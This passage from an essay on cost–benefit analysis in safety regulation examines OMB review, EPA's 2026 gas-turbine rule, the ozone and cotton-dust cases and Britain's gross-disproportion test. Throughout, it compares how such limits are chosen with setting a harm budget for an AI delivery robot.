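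In 24 cases, every change OMB suggested would have weakened protection. The remaining case was about certifying foreign aircraft repair stations, and the disputed provision had no discernible effect on safety.

Some of the changes were large. EPA dropped its plan for new limits on polluted runoff from building sites. It had also proposed two rounds of limits on nitrogen oxides from large ships, the second 30% below the first. After OMB objected, EPA adopted only the first round, which the industry already met. But in one case OMB gave way. It had questioned whether catalytic converters on motorcycles were safe, until the manufacturers themselves said the concern was unfounded.

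For six of the 25 rules, the agency had done a cost–benefit analysis and found that the benefits exceeded the costs. OMB sought to weaken all six, and for three it doesn't seem to have disputed that the benefits were larger. Driesen takes this as evidence that reviewers were not simply basing their decisions on the cost–benefit results.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a rule can have benefits above its costs and still be too strict, like the delivery robot's budget of one collision. To know whether OMB was wrong to ask for a less strict rule, we would need the costs and benefits of the last increase in strictness, not just the totals. Driesen concedes something like this for a rule on fish killed by power plants, where OMB may have thought that a less strict version had a better ratio of benefits to costs.

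His account of snowmobiles is harder to dismiss. EPA proposed halving their pollution, and calculated that the fuel savings alone were more than double the cost of complying. OMB asked it to study more alternatives, check whether particular models would disappear from the market, and quantify the environmental benefits. These were reasonable requests, but visibility and wildlife are very difficult to value, and EPA would have needed the manufacturers' help to analyse individual models. It settled for a 30% cut in carbon monoxide. The demand for analysis led EPA to weaken the limit before anybody had seen the results, because doing the work would have been harder for the agency than giving in.

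OMB also asked for much less analysis when an agency wanted to loosen a limit. In the early 1980s it argued at length with EPA over whether a possible tightening of the national standard for airborne particles needed a cost–benefit analysis, but it cleared abolishing the hydrocarbon standard in two days with no formal analysis. If reviewers require analysis only for stricter rules, they will rarely discover that a looser rule does more harm than good.

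It is unclear how much of this the analysis caused. Driesen's sample covers thirteen months of one administration, and OMB's job includes making rules fit the president's priorities. A White House that wanted less regulation could have pressed for the same 24 changes without any estimates. The sample also begins when a draft reaches OMB, so it would miss a rule that an agency had already tightened because its own economists persuaded it to.

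Cost–benefit analysis has made some rules stricter, though scholars disagree about how many. Richard Morgenstern, a former EPA economist, edited twelve case studies of economic analysis inside the agency. By his count, the analysis reduced costs in all twelve and increased benefits in five. Sunstein cites four of those five as examples of stricter rules. Driesen accepts only the rule on lead in petrol, and considers it an unusually easy case because it saved motorists money.

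One case that Driesen excludes is important here. EPA wanted to reduce pollution from the Navajo Generating Station, a coal-fired power plant that clouded the view over the Grand Canyon. Nobody could agree on what a clearer view was worth, but cost estimates showed that a 90% cut averaged over the year would be cheaper than a less demanding cut EPA had proposed earlier, and the parties agreed on 90%. Driesen leaves the case out because the monetary value of the benefits played almost no part, which is fair in a test of cost–benefit analysis. But the case does show that seeing the cost of safety can lead people to choose a stricter limit when that limit is cheaper.

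### Harms that resist a price

The critics' deeper objection is to what the tables leave out. Ackerman and Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that life, health and nature have no meaningful market price, and that trying to invent one leads officials to neglect whatever the method can't measure. As Driesen describes it, analysts can usually estimate compliance costs from equipment prices. To estimate benefits, they must first predict how many illnesses a rule will prevent, often from animal experiments or from people exposed to much larger doses, and then put a monetary value on each illness. A typical analysis ends with a figure for costs, a wide range for a few of the benefits and a long list of effects with no number.

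Courts can give the effects on that list little weight, as happened with asbestos. EPA studied asbestos for more than a decade before banning it under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The link to health was unusually clear because asbestos causes its own disease, asbestosis, but EPA lacked the data to quantify all the damage. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the ban. The court read the law as requiring a cost–benefit test, criticised EPA's figures and refused to give unquantified benefits much weight. Driesen reports that EPA banned no chemicals under the act in the fifteen years after the ruling. Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

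This is good evidence that a strict cost–benefit test can paralyse regulation, but the orders of 1981 and 1993 don't impose such a test. They require officials to consider the comparison, and where another law sets a different standard, that law prevails. EPA could adopt an arsenic limit of 10 micrograms per litre despite a small estimated net cost because it was free to judge that the uncounted harms mattered.

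Refusing to price a harm doesn't remove the comparison either, because any limit looser than the strictest feasible one still implies a price. Ackerman and Heinzerling have a stronger argument about how people read a table. A reader who sees costs of $100 million, benefits of $60 million and a footnote about kidney disease has to guess whether preventing the disease is worth the missing $40 million, and the easiest choice is to count that benefit as zero.

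### The case for the numbers

Sunstein defends cost–benefit analysis in *Risk and Reason* (2002) by first arguing that people judge a risk partly by how easily they can picture it. A frightening story about toxic waste can therefore lead to more regulation of it than of a less vivid hazard that kills more people. Estimates of lives saved and money spent can correct this, whether that means a stricter rule or a laxer one.

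The spread of spending on safety gives him some support. Hahn and Tetlock plot estimates for 79 rules, mostly from the economist John Morrall. A 1993 rule requiring childproof cigarette lighters cost about $100,000 for each life it was expected to save. A 1991 rule on the disposal of solid waste cost more than $100 billion for each. Rules aimed at accidents tended to be cheaper per life than rules aimed at substances that cause cancer. If these figures are even roughly right, moving money from the second kind of rule to the first would save many more people for the same expense. (The estimates often give the average for a whole rule, so they can't show where within a rule the money was wasted. They also count only deaths, which is hard on a rule that mainly protects groundwater.)

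John Graham, who ran OIRA from 2001 to 2006, tried to use cost–benefit analysis to promote rules as well as to oppose them. His office sent agencies "prompt letters" suggesting new rules that looked worthwhile. One letter urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats in food. Graham and two colleagues later claimed that major rules in the first 44 months of the Bush administration had average benefits of about 13 times their costs, compared with about 5 times in the previous nine years.

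Hahn and Tetlock, who favour cost–benefit analysis, aren't persuaded by that comparison. It leaves out rules whose benefits nobody had valued in dollars, and in 2003 and 2004 alone those rules cost more than $3 billion. It also credits the administration with its predecessor's work. EPA's 2004 rule on diesel engines had benefits about 25 times its costs, but it built on air-quality standards from 1997. Finally, a high average doesn't show whether other worthwhile rules went unwritten.

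The letters are evidence that the White House sometimes asked for more protection. But another legal scholar, Thomas McGarity, counted hundreds of cases by 1991 in which OMB had sought a less stringent rule and at most a handful in which it had sought a stricter one. As Driesen says, the argument from wasted money depends on reviewers pushing for more protection as well as less. If they cut expensive rules without insisting on cheap ones, the regulated companies keep the savings and the neglected risks remain.

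### Why the effect is hard to find

Both camps assume that the analysis changes decisions. Hahn and Tetlock found "little compelling evidence" that it had a large overall effect, although they couldn't rule one out.

The best statistical study Hahn and Tetlock cite is by Scott Farrow, who examined 69 proposed rules from 1967 to 1991. The rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the ones that survived, whereas the gap should have been large if reviewers were weeding out poor value. The final rules were no better value than the proposals, and value didn't improve over time. Hahn and Tetlock also report that, among 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with costs and benefits estimated in dollars, agencies adopted 14 whose costs probably exceeded their benefits, by a total of $2.8 billion a year. This counts against the fear that a visible cost overrides everything else, though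 in some of these cases the law may have left the agency little choice.

Poor analysis could explain the weak effect, since officials can hardly respond to a comparison that isn't in the document. Of 74 EPA analyses in a study by Hahn and Dudley, 69% gave no figure for net benefits. Scores on a 76-item checklist averaged 30.0 for rules before the end of 1990 and 30.5 for later ones, so decades of practice hadn't helped much.

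There is some evidence that cost–benefit estimates influence decisions. Maureen Cropper and colleagues studied the EPA's decisions about 19 pesticides and concluded that the estimated risks and benefits affected which ones it cancelled, as did pressure from growers and environmental groups.

The review's effect is also hard to measure because the records omit rules that agencies never drafted. Suppose an agency considers ten rules but drafts only seven, because it expects the White House to reject the three most expensive. If the White House approves all seven, a researcher with only the drafts would conclude that the review changed nothing, although it had stopped three rules. Officials at the Department of Transportation told Congress's auditors that they did avoid proposing provisions they knew OIRA wouldn't accept. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrent could be the most important effect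 of the analysis, and they consider it a benefit because it may stop wasteful rules. But if the undrafted rules would have been worthwhile, the deterrent is the strongest form of the weakening that critics fear.

The same foresight can make the review look harsher than it is. An agency that wants a 30% cut in emissions and expects OMB to weaken its proposal may propose 50%. If OMB then lowers the figure to 30%, a researcher would record a weakened rule even though the agency got what it wanted. Driesen's 24 cases could include some like this, and the files would not show it.

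It would help to compare these agencies with ones outside the review. The independent regulatory agencies were long exempt from the requirement, but they mostly deal with matters like banking and broadcasting, and their governing laws differ in many other ways. No one has found a group of similar safety limits where officials had the cost–benefit figures for some and not for others.

### Predicted and actual compliance costs

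If agencies routinely overstate compliance costs, officials who weigh them honestly will still choose limits that are too weak. Driesen says that predicted costs usually prove too high. One study he cites, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), compared predictions for 28 rules with the actual results.

They found that estimates of total cost were too high in 14 of the 28 cases and too low in only 3. But much of the error came from misjudging how much the rules would achieve. The predicted cost of each unit of pollution removed was often about right, and when it was wrong, it was too low about as often as too high. The exception was rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, because firms found cheaper methods than the analysts had expected.

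This distinction changes how the error affects a decision. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install a filter at $1 million each, and only 60 do. The total cost is $60 million instead of the predicted $100 million, but the benefits are also 40% smaller, so the ratio of benefits to costs is the same as predicted. An overestimate weakens a limit only when the agency overstates the cost of each unit of safety, and on this evidence that is mainly a risk for rules that let firms choose how to comply.

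Later work had mixed results. In 2005, OMB collected before-and-after comparisons for 47 rules. According to Hahn and Tetlock, it found that cost estimates were slightly more likely to be too high than too low, while benefit estimates were much more likely to be too high. For a 1987 rule on formaldehyde in workplaces, the agency had overestimated costs by a factor of two and benefits by a factor of at least ten. For a 1977 rule on a pesticide used on grapes, EPA estimated the benefits correctly but overestimated the costs by a factor of 20.

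OMB noted that the 47 rules weren't a random sample, and Harrington later showed that small changes in which rules are included can reverse the conclusion. Agencies seldom go back to check their estimates, and academics tend to choose rules that are likely to give an interesting result. Officials therefore have no reliable correction to apply to the next estimate. The claim that regulators always exaggerate costs is no better supported than the industry's claim that they always leave some out.

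### A rule with the health column missing

In all these disputes, the analysts at least tried to value the harm. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, two of the most important air pollutants. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January, when EPA released its analysis of a new rule for gas turbines. Fine particles are specks of soot and chemicals small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. Long-term exposure to these pollutants is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease and early death.

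Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) explains the change by arguing that the agency's past practice often gave the public a "false sense of precision" about the value of reducing these pollutants. EPA singles out a shortcut that multiplies the tons of pollution avoided by an average dollar value per ton. The shortcut ignores where each ton is emitted and what happens to it in the air. EPA also thinks the effects have become more uncertain as pollution has fallen.

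Some of this is right. A ton of nitrogen oxides upwind of a large city can harm far more people than a ton in an empty desert, and a single average hides the difference. But the usual remedy for false precision is to give a wide range, as EPA did for arsenic. EPA was also more tolerant of uncertainty when it estimated compliance costs. It based them on turbines built between 2020 and 2024, which it concedes may not represent a future with more demand from data centres. For smaller turbines, it had no figures for the controls that owners would probably use, so it substituted the cost of a more expensive technology, yet it still reported the results to three significant figures.

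In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, a law professor who later ran OIRA under President Biden, defended cost–benefit analysis against environmentalists who wanted to abandon it, but argued that habitual undercounting of benefits had biased it against regulation. Putting a dollar value on compliance but not on health is an extreme case of that bias. EPA's public summary, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), introduces a table as "the net benefits of the rule", but the table contains only compliance costs and compliance costs avoided.

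### The savings and the tons

The rule raises costs for some turbines and lowers them for others. EPA estimated total added costs of $19.4 million through 2032, discounted at 3%, and avoided costs of $53.2 million to $106.4 million. The net saving is $34 million to $87 million, which the public summary reports as "up to $87 million".

The costs and savings in that sum cover different periods. The savings come mostly from fuel, and EPA counted the fuel that each new turbine would save over a 30-year life. For the turbines that face stricter limits, it counted operating costs only until 2032, when they reach $3.1 million a year. If those costs continued for 30 years from the construction of each turbine, they would add roughly $45 million, and the rule's net effect on industry could range from a cost of $11 million to a saving of $42 million. EPA warns that its figures for the stricter limits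 are probably too high, which would make the result more favorable. But whether the estimate shows a net cost or a net saving depends on how many years of operating costs are included, just as the apparent safety of the simulated runner depended on when its training stopped.

According to the summary, the rule will reduce nitrogen oxides by "up to 296 tons" a year by 2032, which is the best case for the final year. In the worst case, where operators build twice as many of the turbines that are now allowed to pollute more, the reduction in 2032 is 15 tons. Over all the years to 2032, the total change ranges from a reduction of 765 tons to an increase of 220 tons.

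EPA could have shown officials how much the omitted harm mattered without putting a dollar value on health. Under its lower assumption, each year's new high-efficiency turbines save their owners about $10.4 million over their lives, after the higher purchase price, and add 47 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Spread over 30 years at the same 3% discount rate, the saving is about $11,000 per extra ton, or about $9,000 at a 7% rate. Loosening the limit for these turbines is therefore worthwhile only if an extra ton does less than about $9,000 to $11,000 of harm. This threshold leaves out the carbon dioxide avoided by burning less gas. It also assumes that the owner would otherwise buy an inefficient turbine, but at least one recent buyer had chosen an efficient one and cleaned its exhaust instead.

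### Tighter or weaker

Accounts of the rule disagree about whether it tightened or weakened the limits because they use different starting points. The law firm Taft titled its account *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*, while the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law titled its account *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*. The table compares the rule's limits for new turbines burning natural gas with those EPA set in 2006, in parts of nitrogen oxides per million parts of exhaust.

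| New turbine | 2006 limit | 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large, heavily used | 15 | 5 |
| Large, lightly used, lower efficiency | 15 | 9 |
| Large, lightly used, higher efficiency | 15 | 25 |
| Medium, heavily used | 25 | 15 |
| Medium, lightly used | 25 | 25 |
| Small, generating electricity | 42 | 25 |
| Small, driving machinery | 100 | 25 |

"Heavily used" means running at more than 45% of capacity over a year. On paper, five of the limits are stricter than before, and some of the cuts look large. One limit is the same and one is looser.

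Nearly all recent buyers of large, heavily used turbines had already installed selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to turn the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The new limit of 5 therefore mostly matches what the industry was already doing. EPA expected 237 new turbines to come under the rule by 2032, and only 12 of them to face higher costs.

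The final rule is clearly weaker than the one EPA proposed in November 2024, under President Biden, which set limits that relied on catalytic reduction for a much wider range of turbines. *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* (2026), by the engineering consultancy Trinity Consultants, calls the final version "significantly less stringent", and the Sabin Center says it reduces nitrogen oxides by significantly less than the proposal would have.

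EPA defends the one looser limit on technical grounds. Large high-efficiency turbines weren't on the market when it set the limit of 15 in 2006, and some models can't meet that limit without catalytic reduction. These turbines also burn less fuel for the same electricity. This is a reasonable argument for treating them separately, but it doesn't show that a limit of 25 is better than a limit of 15 met with a catalyst, because that depends on how much harm the extra pollution does.

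The Clean Air Task Force, Environmental Defense Fund, Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club petitioned EPA to reconsider the rule and strengthen it. In mid-2026 EPA (2026) issued a correction to the rule, but to fix what it described as inadvertent technical and typographical errors.

### Did the missing figures weaken the limits?

EPA published only the monetary figures for the turbine rule and chose a version much weaker than its proposal. This may seem to show what happens when officials see the cost of safety but not the harm. Based on the delivery-robot table, we would expect someone who looks only at the reward column to pick the loosest limit on offer.

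The law makes this reading doubtful. EPA's final rule notice, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), explains that the Clean Air Act requires the agency to find the best demonstrated method of reducing emissions, taking cost into account, and to set the limit that the method can achieve. EPA usually judges cost per ton of pollution removed, which it says isn't meant to replace a comparison of costs and benefits. Officials could therefore have chosen the same limits even with a full set of health values, since the legal test didn't depend on them. That test also explains why EPA could tighten five limits without publishing a dollar value for the benefits.

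The decision to regulate less may also have caused the omission. The new leadership had promised deregulation, and it would have been awkward to publish a large estimate of lives saved beside a rule weaker than the one the previous leadership had proposed. In that case, the preference for deregulation led to both the weak limits and the missing estimate. The two-day clearances of the 1980s fit this pattern, because officials who wanted to relax a standard did so without waiting for any analysis.

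Comparing 2024 with 2026 can't separate these explanations, because the leadership, the method and the limits all changed together, and companies had commented on the proposal in between. Internal drafts might separate them by showing which decision came first. If officials were still considering the proposed limits when they decided to stop putting a dollar value on health benefits, and then moved to weaker limits, the missing figures would look like a cause of that change. If they had already settled the limits, the omission would only have made the choice easier to defend. A later rule would offer another test, particularly if EPA's staff had calculated the health benefits and its leaders had to decide whether to publish them.

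## Laws that exclude cost or weight it in favour of safety

Lawmakers and courts who fear that a visible price will weaken safety limits have mainly tried two remedies. Some forbid officials to consider cost, and others let officials consider it but give safety more weight. The Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider cost when it decides how clean the nation's air must be. The act's section on new pollution sources, however, tells EPA to consider cost, so the agency could do so when it limited pollution from gas turbines.

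### Air-quality standards based on health alone

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national limits for ozone, fine particles and other common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". When EPA tightened the ozone and particle limits in 1997, a trucking association, other businesses and several states sued. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that EPA may not consider compliance costs when setting these limits.

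The challengers argued that a very strict limit could damage health by closing factories and impoverishing workers, much as critics of the arsenic rule argued about water bills. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted that this could happen but found that Congress had known about the danger and dealt with it elsewhere in the act. States decide which polluters must cut emissions and can choose the cheapest methods, and EPA can give some areas more time. Cost therefore affects how and when an area meets the limit, but not the limit itself.

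In a separate opinion, Justice Breyer gave a good reason for excluding cost. Congress wanted the act to force companies to invent better pollution controls, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of technology that doesn't exist yet. Arguments about such estimates could also delay a limit for years. In 1970 a senator warned that a required 90% cut in car emissions could "force [the automobile] industry out of existence". The catalytic converter then made large cuts possible without destroying the industry. A reward–cost frontier has the same weakness, because it shows what engineers can achieve today, and a strict limit may give them a reason to improve on it.

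Excluding cost also makes it hard for EPA to justify choosing one limit over a slightly lower one. The challengers pointed out that ozone and fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero. The Court replied that "requisite" means "sufficient, but not more than necessary", but that leaves open how much risk is too much. Breyer answered that EPA can consider which risks people ordinarily tolerate. People call football equipment safe even though they would reject drinking water that carried the same risk. That is sensible, but people accept the risks of football partly because they would miss the game. A judgement about acceptable risk can therefore take into account what people would have to give up for more safety, even if nobody states it.

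### Cotton dust and what an industry can afford

American workplace law excludes cost differently. Workers who breathe cotton dust for years can develop byssinosis, or brown lung, and at least 1 in 12 current and retired cotton mill workers had its most disabling form. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in yarn-making to 200 micrograms per cubic metre. OSHA expected 13% of workers to have at least a mild form of the disease at that limit, compared with 25% at the 500 micrograms the industry had proposed. Unions wanted 100, but OSHA thought the industry lacked the technology to meet it.

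OSHA estimated that the whole standard would cost the industry $656.5 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling* reported an industry figure of $2.5 billion. The companies sued, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs and the benefits.

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA did not have to compare costs and benefits when it set standards for harmful substances. The law told OSHA to protect workers from these substances "to the extent feasible", and the Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done". It reasoned that Congress had already placed workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it impossible, so a standard that struck a different balance would have broken the law.

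OSHA still had to check that the industry could afford the limit. This is like choosing the strictest budget on a reward–cost frontier at which the system remains viable, without asking whether the last reduction in harm was worth the lost reward. Workers in a struggling industry can therefore get less protection than workers in a rich one, even if the dust is equally dangerous. Companies also have a reason to claim that a limit would ruin them.

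The companies objected that OSHA might waste money on one hazard when the same money could save more workers from another. The Court didn't deny this, but suggested that the argument applied to choosing which hazards to regulate, not to deciding how strictly to regulate one of them. If nobody ever compares the hazards, the companies' objection remains unaddressed.

The ban on weighing cost protected the cotton-dust limit from a change of government. The Reagan administration wanted to reconsider the standard and possibly apply a cost–benefit test, so the Labor Secretary asked the Court to send the case back to him. The Court refused and upheld most of the standard.

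### The ozone standard withdrawn in 2011

The ban on considering cost did less to protect a proposed ozone limit. In 2008, under President George W. Bush, EPA lowered the limit from 0.084 parts per million to 0.075. Under President Obama, it reconsidered that limit and in January 2010 proposed one between 0.060 and 0.070. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone Air Quality Standards*, as many as 96% of the counties that monitored ozone might have had to reduce emissions.

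EPA published the cost of each option, even though it couldn't consider cost when choosing a limit, because presidential orders require an analysis of major rules. The table gives estimates for 2020 from EPA's *Summary of the updated Regulatory Impact Analysis (RIA) for the Reconsideration*, which accompanied the 2010 proposal. Each row compares a limit with the old one of 0.084. Amounts are in billions of 2006 dollars. The benefits are discounted at 7% and include those from lower particle pollution.

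| Limit (parts per million) | Cost | Benefit | Early deaths avoided per year | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 7.6–8.8 | 6.4–15 | 760–2,100 | 3.1 |
| 0.070 | 19–25 | 11–31 | 1,500–4,300 | 1.4 |
| 0.065 | 32–44 | 19–53 | 2,500–7,200 | 0.7 |
| 0.060 | 52–90 | 30–87 | 4,000–12,000 | −4.8 |

The last column gives the median result from 168 combinations of health studies and cost methods. EPA warned that these combinations don't show how likely each result is.

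An official allowed to weigh cost could have defended either keeping the limit at 0.075 or tightening it to 0.070, because the estimated costs and benefits of tightening overlap so much. Tightening would have added roughly $11–16 billion in costs and $5–16 billion in benefits, and prevented about 700 to 2,200 more early deaths a year.

In July 2011, EPA sent the White House a final draft of its *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2011), which set the limit at 0.070 parts per million and stated that EPA could not consider the cost of meeting it. On 2 September, President Obama asked EPA to withdraw the draft. His *Statement on the Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2011) cites the importance of reducing "regulatory burdens and regulatory uncertainty" while the economy recovered, and adds that EPA would have to reconsider the limit in 2013 anyway.

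Cass Sunstein, the scholar who had called the arsenic decision a close one, now ran the White House office that reviews rules. In his letter returning the draft (Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, 2011), he acknowledged that the Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider cost. He gave other reasons for reconsidering: the law didn't require a new limit yet, the draft relied on a review of the science from 2006, and other recent rules would also reduce ozone. Near the end, he added that the president had directed him to "minimize regulatory costs and burdens".

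Legal Planet's *The Ozone Rule* (2011) points out that Sunstein didn't argue that the costs of the new limit exceeded its benefits. If he had, he would have openly admitted in the letter that the White House was weighing costs, which EPA had to ignore. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Five Years Ago Today* considers the reference to cost unlawful, and cites a New York Times report that the main motive was fear of losing the 2012 election. Cost and the election are compatible explanations, because voters might have blamed the president for the cost of the limit.

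For four years, Obama's decision had the same practical effect as choosing the weaker limit, because EPA didn't complete the promised review and adopt 0.070 until October 2015. The best defence of the decision is that he chose when to issue a new limit, not how strict it should be. EPA had reopened the 2008 limit voluntarily, and states would have wasted some work planning for a limit that might soon change.

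By then the estimated cost had fallen sharply. The American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* (2015) puts the cost of moving from 0.075 to 0.070 at $1.4 billion a year outside California, compared with the $11–16 billion implied by the earlier table. The two figures cover different areas and years, and other pollution rules had since come into force, so the difference is not simply an error in the first estimate. Still, anyone who opposed the limit in 2011 because of its cost was relying on the earlier, much higher estimate.

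### How a forbidden price can return

*EPA analyzes its proposed ozone rules* (2007) reports that EPA officials said they hadn't used their published cost analysis to choose the proposed ozone limit. That may be true, but an outsider couldn't check it. Telling officials to disregard a cost figure may not remove its effect, since Simonson's students were influenced by batteries they knew they couldn't choose.

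The 2011 draft is ambiguous in the same way. EPA chose 0.070, the loosest and cheapest limit in its proposed range, and justified it on health grounds. Health may have been the only reason, but EPA would have written the same justification if its leaders had privately thought 0.065 too expensive. Others could check EPA's reasoning about cost for arsenic because EPA had to defend it in public, but they cannot check a cost judgement that EPA denies having made.

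In *Whitman*, Scalia wrote for the Court that proof EPA had secretly weighed cost would be a reason to strike down the resulting limit. That threat may discourage officials from writing down their views on cost. It was also little help in 2011, because the White House stopped the new limit before there was anything to strike down.

Officials can also bring cost back into a decision by calling it something else. The act requires a separate ozone limit to protect "public welfare", which includes crops, forests and "economic values". In that definition, "economic values" refers to damage done by pollution. But in a letter about the Bush administration's draft, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (2008) complained that EPA hadn't evaluated how a separate limit for vegetation would affect economic values. This treats the effects of the limit as if they were effects of the pollution,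 which could allow compliance costs to be considered. The Court in *Whitman* had ruled that EPA can't consider those costs for the welfare limit either.

The political scientist Melnick, in *The Politics of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argues that even supporters of health-only limits usually accept weak enforcement, exemptions and delays. Congressman Henry Waxman criticised EPA for considering cost when it limited hazardous pollutants, but in 1983 he attacked the agency for punishing areas that failed to meet the ozone limit, and he helped extend their deadlines. Melnick thinks divided government encourages this. Congress sets exaggerated goals because it expects the executive to weaken them, and the executive does so partly because it finds them unrealistic.

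Waxman's position is less contradictory than it looks, since the act was designed to let cost affect deadlines. A strict goal with a late deadline can still achieve a great deal. EPA's 2011 draft reports that 94 of the 101 areas that had violated the 1979 ozone standard later met it. This doesn't prove that excluding cost caused the improvement, but it counts against the idea that health-only limits are merely symbolic. But delays expose people to pollution, and when EPA chooses the limit, it doesn't have to compare that harm with the money saved.

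### Gross disproportion in Britain

American jurors sometimes punish a company for comparing safety with money. British law requires employers to make that comparison, but they must give safety more weight than cost.

The "gross disproportion" test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a rock fall in an underground roadway. His employer had to keep the roadway secure unless doing so was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and must do so before an accident happens. The employer can leave out a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it hadn't shown that the burden was that large.

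The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 applied the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" to employers generally, and an accused employer has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. In mathematical terms, the employer must take a precaution unless

cost of the precaution > k × value of the harm it prevents

where k is greater than 1. An ordinary cost–benefit test sets k at 1.

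The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the act, doesn't prescribe a single value for k. Its guidance on cost–benefit analysis cites figures from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. The guidance gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The expected harm over the plant's 25-year life is valued at about £9,300. If k is 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

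HSE also doesn't let employers use the calculation to avoid a specific legal duty or defend obviously poor engineering, and an employer can't skip a precaution just because its own finances are weak. By contrast, OSHA had to consider whether the cotton industry could afford to meet the limit OSHA set.

For the delivery robot, a factor of 3 makes a collision that does 10 units of harm count as 30. A budget of one collision is then worth 30 (60 − 30), and a budget of two is worth 15 (75 − 60). The best budget falls from 2 to 1, which is too strict if a collision really does 10 units of harm.

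The weight is more useful when the harm estimate is too low. If an analyst estimates the harm at 4 instead of 10, an official making an ordinary comparison would choose a budget of 4. A weight of 3 raises the estimate to 12, and the official chooses 2, the best budget for the true harm. The weight can also compensate when the people who receive the reward are not the ones who get hurt.

Too large a factor can rule out useful activities. With a factor of 10, one collision would count as 100, more than the 60 units of reward the robot earns under its strictest budget, so the official would have to leave it in the depot. An economist could also object that spending £10 to prevent £1 of harm wastes money that might have prevented more harm elsewhere. This objection is strongest when the harm estimate is good and the savings would go to other safety measures. If the company would keep the savings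 as profit, the weight takes nothing away from safety elsewhere.

HSE's guidance sets out how employers should decide, but doesn't show that they choose stricter limits as a result. Testing that would require a comparison with similar workplaces where employers used a factor of 1, which British law doesn't permit.

### Medical devices made safe "as far as possible"

European medical device law appeared to exclude cost, but manufacturers and regulators disagreed for years about whether it did. A 1993 directive required manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Many followed ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that discussed the British-style goal of making risks as low as reasonably practicable.

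The European edition of that standard, published in 2012, added a warning that this goal includes an economic element. It stated that the directive allowed no economic considerations, so manufacturers couldn't use cost as a reason to accept a risk. Taken literally, "as far as possible" sets no stopping point, because a manufacturer can almost always run another test, buy a purer material or add another backup battery.

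The regulation that replaced the directive in 2017 kept the phrase but defined it. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer can therefore reject an extra alarm on an insulin pump if the alarm would make the pump harder to use and leave patients worse off. The definition settles the dispute because it covers a safety measure's drawbacks for patients but doesn't mention the manufacturer's costs.

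The same distinction would be useful for AI systems, because a reward can include both kinds of loss. If the delivery robot carries medicine, slower deliveries can hurt patients, and an official should count that harm. The official would leave the operator's lost profit out of the decision.

However, a simple ratio of benefit to harm is a poor rule for deciding how far to tighten a safety budget. The robot earns 60 units of reward per collision at a budget of 1, 37.5 at a budget of 2 and 11.5 at a budget of 8. On a concave curve, tightening the limit generally raises this ratio even when it removes more benefit than harm, so an official maximising it would always choose the strictest budget that leaves some reward. In practice, manufacturers and the bodies that certify their products judge benefits and risks more broadly, which avoids the problem but is harder to check.

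Cost can also influence that judgement indirectly. The regulation requires manufacturers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which usually means accepted good practice rather than the most advanced technology available. What an industry accepts as good practice depends partly on what its members have found affordable, so a company that can't mention cost may still compare its device with competitors' products that were designed to a budget.

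### An outer limit with the curve shown only inside it

An AI developer or regulator could combine these approaches by setting an outer limit on the harm a system may ever do before anyone looks at how much performance safety would sacrifice. A group that sees only evidence about harm would set this limit. A different official would then choose the working budget from the part of the reward–cost frontier within the limit. If the limit for the delivery robot were 4 collisions, the official would see the rewards for budgets of 1, 2 and 4 collisions, but not 8.

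*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) suggested that an industrial risk is normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if the yearly chance of death is above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public. Below these limits, employers compare cost and risk using the gross-disproportion test. Once the risk falls to about 1 in a million a year, HSE doesn't usually expect further action. HSE doesn't hide the savings from exceeding these limits, so it hasn't tested whether hiding them helps.

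The main objection is that evidence about harm alone may not show where to put the outer limit. EPA had this difficulty with ozone, and an AI system could also do some harm under any budget that lets it operate. Hiding the part of the curve for looser budgets could then keep officials from noticing that a limit is bad. For example, if a collision did only 1 unit of harm, the best budget would be 8, but an official shown only budgets up to 4 would not discover this.

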